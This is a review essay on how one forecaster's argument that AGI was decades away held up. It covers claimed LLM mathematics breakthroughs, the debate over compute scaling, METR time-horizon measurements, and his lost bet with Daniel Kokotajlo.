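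On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written in the language (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Volunteers had verified it by the next day. They confirmed that the code proves the accepted formal statement of the hypothesis and ran the proof through several independently written checkers (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Sutherland logged all 175,187 modules of the code compiling without an error (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

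People cared about the result, and it took more than checking cases. No human proof has undercut it either. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, records that a 940-page human-written draft proof by Alessandro Masullo appeared on the same day, and that readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. Wyeth's doubt about who directed the work does apply, though. Torres cites an article in *Quanta Magazine* that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's single prompts. The proof alone therefore can't show how much an LLM could do without Alpöge. The October results are better evidence of that, though each is less famous.

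These were not isolated successes. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) writes that dozens of open problems had been solved within a few months, and sees no precedent for this in the history of science. People solved some of them with heavy help from AI, so they are better evidence of LLMs' effect on mathematics than of what LLMs do alone.

This refutes the crux as Wyeth stated it, because one exception disproves the claim that LLMs have "never" done anything important. The October results also meet his later standard of open conjectures that nobody had constructed for the purpose. The evidence is strongest in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. The early candidates from chemistry and biology needed laboratory tests, and Wyeth's complaint about writing is a matter of taste.

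### Large results, old ideas?

In 2026 Thane Ruthenis, who had called Wyeth's view plausible in the original thread, defended the narrower claim that all of LLMs' results so far were "conceptually stale", though he accepted that the models were becoming superhuman at some kinds of mathematics. He described the results as counterexamples and other laborious constructions, which the models had assembled from known pieces by known methods. He included OpenAI's solution, released in September, to the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. He thought the construction taught mathematicians little, although people had failed to find it even with a $1 million prize on offer.

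Ruthenis's most interesting argument is about the order of the results. If having new ideas were just a harder version of what LLMs already do, small new ideas should have appeared well before a result as big as Navier–Stokes. He had seen none, so he suspected that LLMs are the wrong kind of system for the job. A program that writes random proofs would also prove every theorem eventually, but it would take too long to be useful.

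The history of the fluid equations offers some support for this. When Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released related results they had obtained with the help of LLMs, Buckmaster credited the basic idea to two human mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had pursued it for several years.

But the claim about counterexamples has not held up. Leech and colleagues count only 78 of the 372 October results (21 per cent) as counterexamples. Ruthenis does not discuss the October results or the Riemann proof, and he could reply that a general proof can be stale too.

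His argument about order also has a likely exception. Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro solved one of Paul Erdős's problems, about sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Jared Lichtman, who had spent four years proving a related conjecture, described the solution as worthy of "The Book", Erdős's name for an imaginary volume of the most beautiful proofs. The result is small, and it came months before Navier–Stokes.

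Mathematicians' reactions to the October release suggest that the line between old and new ideas is blurry. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recalled the saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they keep reusing. One of his own is to replace a geometric shape with a certain object from another branch of mathematics. He found this trick, and two papers that use it, in OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Ruthenis's standard would count these as known pieces, while Wyeth's would count them as novel connections, of which LLMs had supposedly made precisely zero. If reusing a trick in an unexpected place doesn't count as new, then neither does much of what good mathematicians do, and AnthonyC's objection that most human experts would also fail the test applies again.

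Vladimir_Nesov gave Ruthenis a more general reply, that a conceptual discovery may just be many incremental ones, each building on the last. On this view, LLMs already make incremental discoveries quickly but absorb them slowly, mostly when a developer trains the next model. If they absorbed them faster, the small steps would gradually add up to what people call a new concept. This is speculative, but it explains the same observations without assuming two kinds of thinking. It also connects the dispute to the lack of lasting memory that Wyeth had suspected from the start.

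The strongest evidence against Ruthenis would be a concept from an LLM that mathematicians adopt and use on other problems. Aaronson (2026) expects this in *The Mathocalypse*, where he has "no doubt" that people will be able to do all sorts of new things with the clever new ideas in the October papers once they understand them. But he was writing within days of the release, when almost nobody had had time to try. One commenter who agreed with Ruthenis suggested a related sign of great mathematics, which is that even experts have to learn new ways of thinking before they can follow it. The commenter said that people with the right background had understood the LLMs' results at once.

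No one can yet follow the Riemann proof, perhaps only because it is so long. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to explanations of the proof's "new ideas", while Torres cites a number theorist who says it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Both descriptions may be right. If mathematicians can eventually reduce the proof to a few unfamiliar ideas that work elsewhere, Ruthenis will have been wrong about the most important case. If it remains an enormous assembly of known methods, it will be a good example for him, although it will still have settled a question that people had failed to answer for 167 years.

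## Why did Wyeth expect AGI to be far off, and what changed his mind?

Wyeth based his guess of decades mainly on the history of neural networks, but he also thought LLM progress was slowing. He wrote that it had been reasonable to hope transformers would soon lead to AGI while OpenAI was moving quickly from GPT-2 to GPT-4, but "we just aren't in that situation anymore". His evidence was that nobody had produced a GPT-5-level series of models. About a year later, he thought AGI was more likely than not to arrive very soon.

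### The missing GPT-5

In the comment thread, Julian Bradshaw checked the GPT release dates. GPT-2 came out 248 days after GPT-1, GPT-3 took another 469 days, and GPT-4 another 1,020. Each wait was about twice as long as the last, so on that pattern GPT-5 wasn't due until September 2028. Bradshaw also thought that o1, which OpenAI had previewed 18 months after GPT-4, was enough of an improvement to count as the next model.

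Wyeth replied that if the wait between GPT models kept doubling, progress would soon slow to the scale of decades, with GPT-6 arriving in about 2039 and GPT-7 in about 2062. But he admitted that the slowdown had begun before GPT-4, which made his remark about racing potentially misleading. He also doubted the waits were comparable, because investment had grown so much. Bradshaw largely agreed, saying that steady improvement takes exponentially more money, so progress slows "unless you go crazy on investment", which companies were doing.

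Sam Altman had just said that GPT-5 was months away, but Thane Ruthenis thought the name would mislead people. It could mean a product that combined OpenAI's existing models, or an LLM at least 100 times as big as GPT-4. Ruthenis expected the larger model in 2026, because data centres powerful enough to train it were only just opening. Bradshaw pointed out that an OpenAI executive had called the coming product "unified". Ruthenis accepted that "wrapper" had been too simple a word, but still expected little more than OpenAI's existing products combined.

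GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, the date of Willison's article on its characteristics and pricing. That was 877 days after GPT-4, so the gaps between numbered releases had stopped growing, and GPT-6 Astra followed about 13 months later. But if Ruthenis was right about the naming, these dates mostly reflect when OpenAI chose to use a new number.

Wyeth had proposed a better test, which was whether GPT-5 would start doing anything important. The early evidence was ambiguous. GPT-5 suggested a key step in a proof by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, after Aaronson had corrected several wrong attempts. Wyeth wondered whether he should admit defeat, but became less impressed when a human researcher found a better step.

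### How much scaling was left?

Vladimir_Nesov objected to the claim that progress had stalled, arguing that most of the growth in computing power was still to come. He estimated that GPT-4's training took 2 × 10²⁵ operations and expected the $150 billion training systems of 2028 to reach 5 × 10²⁸. Wyeth partly accepted this objection.

Nesov also argued that training systems would grow from the 20 megawatts used for GPT-4 to 5 gigawatts by 2028–2030, whether or not the models improved much. If they didn't, progress would be slower in the 2030s without new ideas. Much of whatever chance scaling has of producing a large advance therefore falls within a few years. Someone who gives scaling only a 20 per cent chance of producing AGI should still put most of that 20 per cent before about 2030 and spread only the rest of the forecast over decades, but Wyeth's essay didn't weight the early years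 this way.

So far, some of the best models have needed little of this growth. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. That is less than five times Nesov's figure for GPT-4. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, but still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

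This supports Wyeth's argument that raw scale was usually not the bottleneck, but it weakens his forecast. If the better algorithms count as the conceptual insights he was waiting for, those insights took less than two years to arrive. If they were only a lot of engineering improvements, LLMs got much better without the insights. Nesov was right that it was premature to declare a stall, but he had expected the gains to come largely from scale, and most of his experiment hasn't been run for these models. Other companies may have used more compute than Anthropic.

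### Would LLMs speed up AI research?

Wyeth considered the objection that LLMs might help researchers find whatever is missing even if LLMs themselves stay limited, but he took it "somewhat-but-not-very seriously". He wrote that LLMs would be useful for coding, but that the internet is too, and it "didn't rapidly set off a singularity in coding speed". He suspected motivated reasoning, in which people who already felt sure that AGI was near noticed the limits of LLMs and then appealed to faster research to defend their conclusion.

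Robert Cousineau thought this underrated both technologies. He argued that the internet had greatly increased the number of programmers and helped them share knowledge, and he expected that without it computers would have less than a fifth of their current economic impact. Capable programmers were also choosing to use LLMs, and he trusted them to know whether the tools were better than what they could find online.

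Wyeth answered that he did expect LLMs to be better than the internet, but that "not every positive feedback loop is a singularity". He expected excellent autocomplete, but no drop-in replacements for software engineers any time soon. He also thought the long trend of chips getting cheaper and faster was ending, and he wasn't sure which effect would be larger. Cousineau's estimate does not really contradict him, because a fivefold effect on the economic impact of computing is enormous but built up over decades.

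Faster coding need not speed up research by the same factor, because coding is only part of the work. If coding takes 40 per cent of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the project still needs 60 per cent of the original time for everything else, plus 4 per cent for the coding. It therefore finishes only about 1.6 times as fast. For a much larger speedup, AI has to take over the other work too, such as choosing experiments and interpreting them.

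The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent.

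*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, points the other way. METR used OpenAI's figures on how badly its models predict unseen text before any RL, and calculated that this error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. This is direct evidence against Wyeth's earlier claim that prediction "seems to be stalling". It is weaker evidence that AI is speeding up research, because the acceleration could have other causes. Wyeth was wrong about autocomplete, since AI now does far more than finish a programmer's lines, but his doubt about a runaway loop has held up better.

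### How far apart were the dates?

Ruthenis called Wyeth's picture "a pretty plausible way the world could be" but still expected the Singularity, when AI transforms the world beyond recognition, sometime in the 2030s. Wyeth replied that things would be "interesting" by 2045 one way or another, so their disagreement was small on a log scale. Measured from 2025, 2045 is only twice as far away as 2035. The people Wyeth was arguing against expected AGI in about two years, a tenth of the time to 2045.

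The commenter Noosphere89 thought AGI would probably arrive by 2040 to 2050 at the latest. If it hadn't, Noosphere89 would doubt that AI would reach what people on LessWrong expected within a lifetime. Wyeth's range was much wider. He thought there was a 20 to 25 per cent chance that AGI would not arrive until a few decades after scientists understand the brain, and that in that case it could easily be 100 to 250 years off. He also remembered when people thought 2045 was a bit aggressive as a forecast for AGI.

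### What METR measures

Later in 2025, the argument moved from release dates to a graph. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed measuring a model by its time horizon: how long people typically take over tasks that the model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs the model on the same ones. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, which can be written as

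p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is one half.

The horizon measures how long a task takes a human, so a model with a five-hour horizon may finish a five-hour task in minutes. It may also fail at much shorter tasks. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, but its horizon for 80 per cent success was about half an hour. Those two figures make k about 0.6, so the curve predicts that the model fails more than a quarter of one-hour tasks and completes about a third of 16-hour tasks.

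In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), METR researcher David Rein says the measure is attractive because it puts very different tests on one scale, from 2010s language exercises that take people a few seconds to software problems that take hours. On that scale, progress looked exponential. The horizon had doubled about every seven months, and with the newer reasoning models it seemed to be doubling every four.

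The measure has serious limits. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025 the horizons of leading models were mostly between one and four hours, a range in which METR had just 14 tasks. Extra training on cybersecurity exercises and machine-learning code could therefore raise a model's score without making it more capable in general. The discussion of *How to game the METR plot* gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.5 of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Opus 4.5 succeeded on about a quarter of the tasks that take people two to four hours and about half of those that take four to sixteen, even though the curve assumes that longer tasks are harder.

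The tasks are also cleaner than ordinary work. When METR tested an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on real software projects, it reviewed four of the model's code changes that had passed automatic tests and found that none was good enough to use as it stood.

### Where did the line lead?

Wyeth attacked the excitement over the graph in *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* (2025). His main target was *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI far surpasses people before 2030, though its authors told him they had nearly finished it before METR's paper appeared. He thought the line had too few points to support such a forecast and didn't point to AGI by 2030 anyway. METR's own extrapolation reached tasks of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. Important new ideas tend to take at least a month and perhaps as long as a doctoral thesis, so Wyeth read the graph as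 allowing human-level AI between about mid-2030 and 2040, which happened to match his own median.

Wyeth needed the trend in the graph to slow down to get the later part of that range. If a thesis takes four years at 2,000 working hours a year, it is 48 times as long as a one-month task, which is fewer than six doublings. At seven months per doubling, that adds a little over three years, so the trend would reach a thesis between about 2032 and 2034 rather than in 2040.

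AnthonyC doubted that a thesis was the right comparison, because a student breaks it into short tasks and gets regular feedback. An AI that could reliably do a week's work might therefore complete a doctorate with a competent adviser. Wyeth replied that his own doctorate felt more like one integrated project. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR staff member, later made a similar point to AnthonyC's. People can hardly divide an hour of debugging between them, because each action depends on everything before it, but once a job takes several weeks of full-time work, the idea of a time horizon may start to make less sense.

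Wyeth also argued that the graph mixed two kinds of progress. Models without reasoning training seemed to have stalled at horizons of a few minutes in 2023, and reasoning models had then pushed the line up by searching for answers. A commenter's figures weaken this argument. GPT-4o had a horizon of 9 minutes, but two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were not reasoning models, reached 18 and 28 minutes. AnthonyC asked why adding a second way to make progress shouldn't speed up progress overall. Wyeth agreed that this was at least a reasonable reading, but saw no principled reason to expect a straight line.

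Wyeth's best argument was against forecasts that METR's trend would steepen as AI sped up AI research. Programmers had already been using AI assistants while METR collected its data, so the existing slope should include some of the benefit. He also thought the forecasters' reasoning was circular, because fast trial and error leads to AGI only if the current approach can get there. One commenter replied that five years of such trial and error had taken machines from being unable to hold a conversation to writing programs, so the burden of proof was on the doubters.

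When asked what would change his mind, Wyeth said mainly novel insights from LLMs, but also METR's results if they held up. In 2026 he added a note to the top of the post saying "It looks like I was wrong!"

### The bet with Daniel Kokotajlo

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had asked Wyeth for a forecast so that neither of them could later cherry-pick facts. Wyeth predicted no superhuman AI engineers before 2030, while Kokotajlo saw a 50 per cent chance of them by mid-2028. Kokotajlo wanted a prediction they could check sooner, so he asked whether METR's time horizons would level off within a year instead of growing at least fourfold. Wyeth said yes, though he was more confident that they wouldn't grow sixteenfold in two years. Kokotajlo said that his timelines would lengthen significantly if the trend faltered, and Wyeth said that if it continued he would be "very worried that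 AGI is near".

They then bet on whether horizons would plateau before 8 hours. A forum user who sided with Kokotajlo described the bet as being about whether horizons would reach at least 8 hours by 2027. Wyeth increasingly suspected that recent progress was partly an illusion caused by models overfitting to benchmarks, and he trusted METR to expose this before the 8-hour mark. He also noticed that LLMs still needed elaborate help to finish a Pokémon game, which he guessed took about as much agency as a four-hour task.

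Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when METR published its paper in March 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes, so 8 hours was only three doublings away. That would take 21 months at the older pace and 12 at the newer one. After Opus 4.5's score, Wyeth wrote "Well, guess I was wrong" and expected to lose. Claude Opus 4.6 settled the bet in early 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives its horizon as about 12 hours but warns readers not to take the number literally. Wyeth said that Kokotajlo had "easily won", although both had hoped Kokotajlo would lose. Kokotajlo asked for the money to go to the charity GiveDirectly.

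One score above 8 hours could be a fluke because there are so few long tasks, but later results make that unlikely. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, agents already seem to have a time horizon of more than a hundred hours on some kinds of software tasks.

However, the bet is better evidence about METR's tasks than about AGI. Another forum user had told Kokotajlo that the trend could easily reach 8 hours without giving companies a model that could do an engineer's work for a day. Wyeth could have fallen back on that argument, but he had already named the trend as something that would change his mind.

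### What changed Wyeth's mind

He had begun to revise his view before he lost. In late 2025, less than a year after publishing *My model of what is going on with LLMs*, he wrote that it "already does not seem to hold up very well". He had underestimated how far reasoning models could scale. He had also doubted that the techniques behind text prediction would "just happen" to solve RL, but he was now more convinced that labs could consistently turn money into capabilities by training transformers.

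Wyeth's change of mind was partly self-criticism. He thought his work on AIXI might be less useful for forecasting than direct experience with the models. He also suspected that optimism had led him into motivated reasoning, which he had accused others of in the essay. He had hoped certain obstacles would stop the laboratories, so he had not treated the laboratories as competent adversaries.

Wyeth still had several doubts. He thought agents weren't yet very useful outside coding and were still weakest at long sequences of decisions, as in Pokémon. He hadn't seen a very convincing original insight from an LLM, and he acknowledged that his earlier view might turn out to be more right. But if he had to bet, he wrote, "the writing is on the wall", a phrase he had used in the essay for the opposite conclusion.

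Wyeth changed his mind before LLMs had clearly passed the test he had called his crux. He came close to saying they had passed when OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had solved an open problem in learning theory without help, which he thought might be the first result to meet his bar for an original insight. The larger mathematical results came after he had conceded the bet.

When he conceded, he wrote that very short timelines were now more likely than not, "though still with a heavy-tailed distribution", meaning he still saw a substantial chance that AGI would take far longer. He said this view didn't rest only, or even mainly, on METR's numbers. He also began to shift his plans towards research that could yield results sooner and jobs that would give him more influence in the near term.

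Wyeth promised to write soon about how the essay had held up. In the meantime, he said its predictions were probably wrong, but some that followed from the same model, such as the difficulty of getting neuralese to work, seemed to have survived. He wrote that months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which has looped layers.
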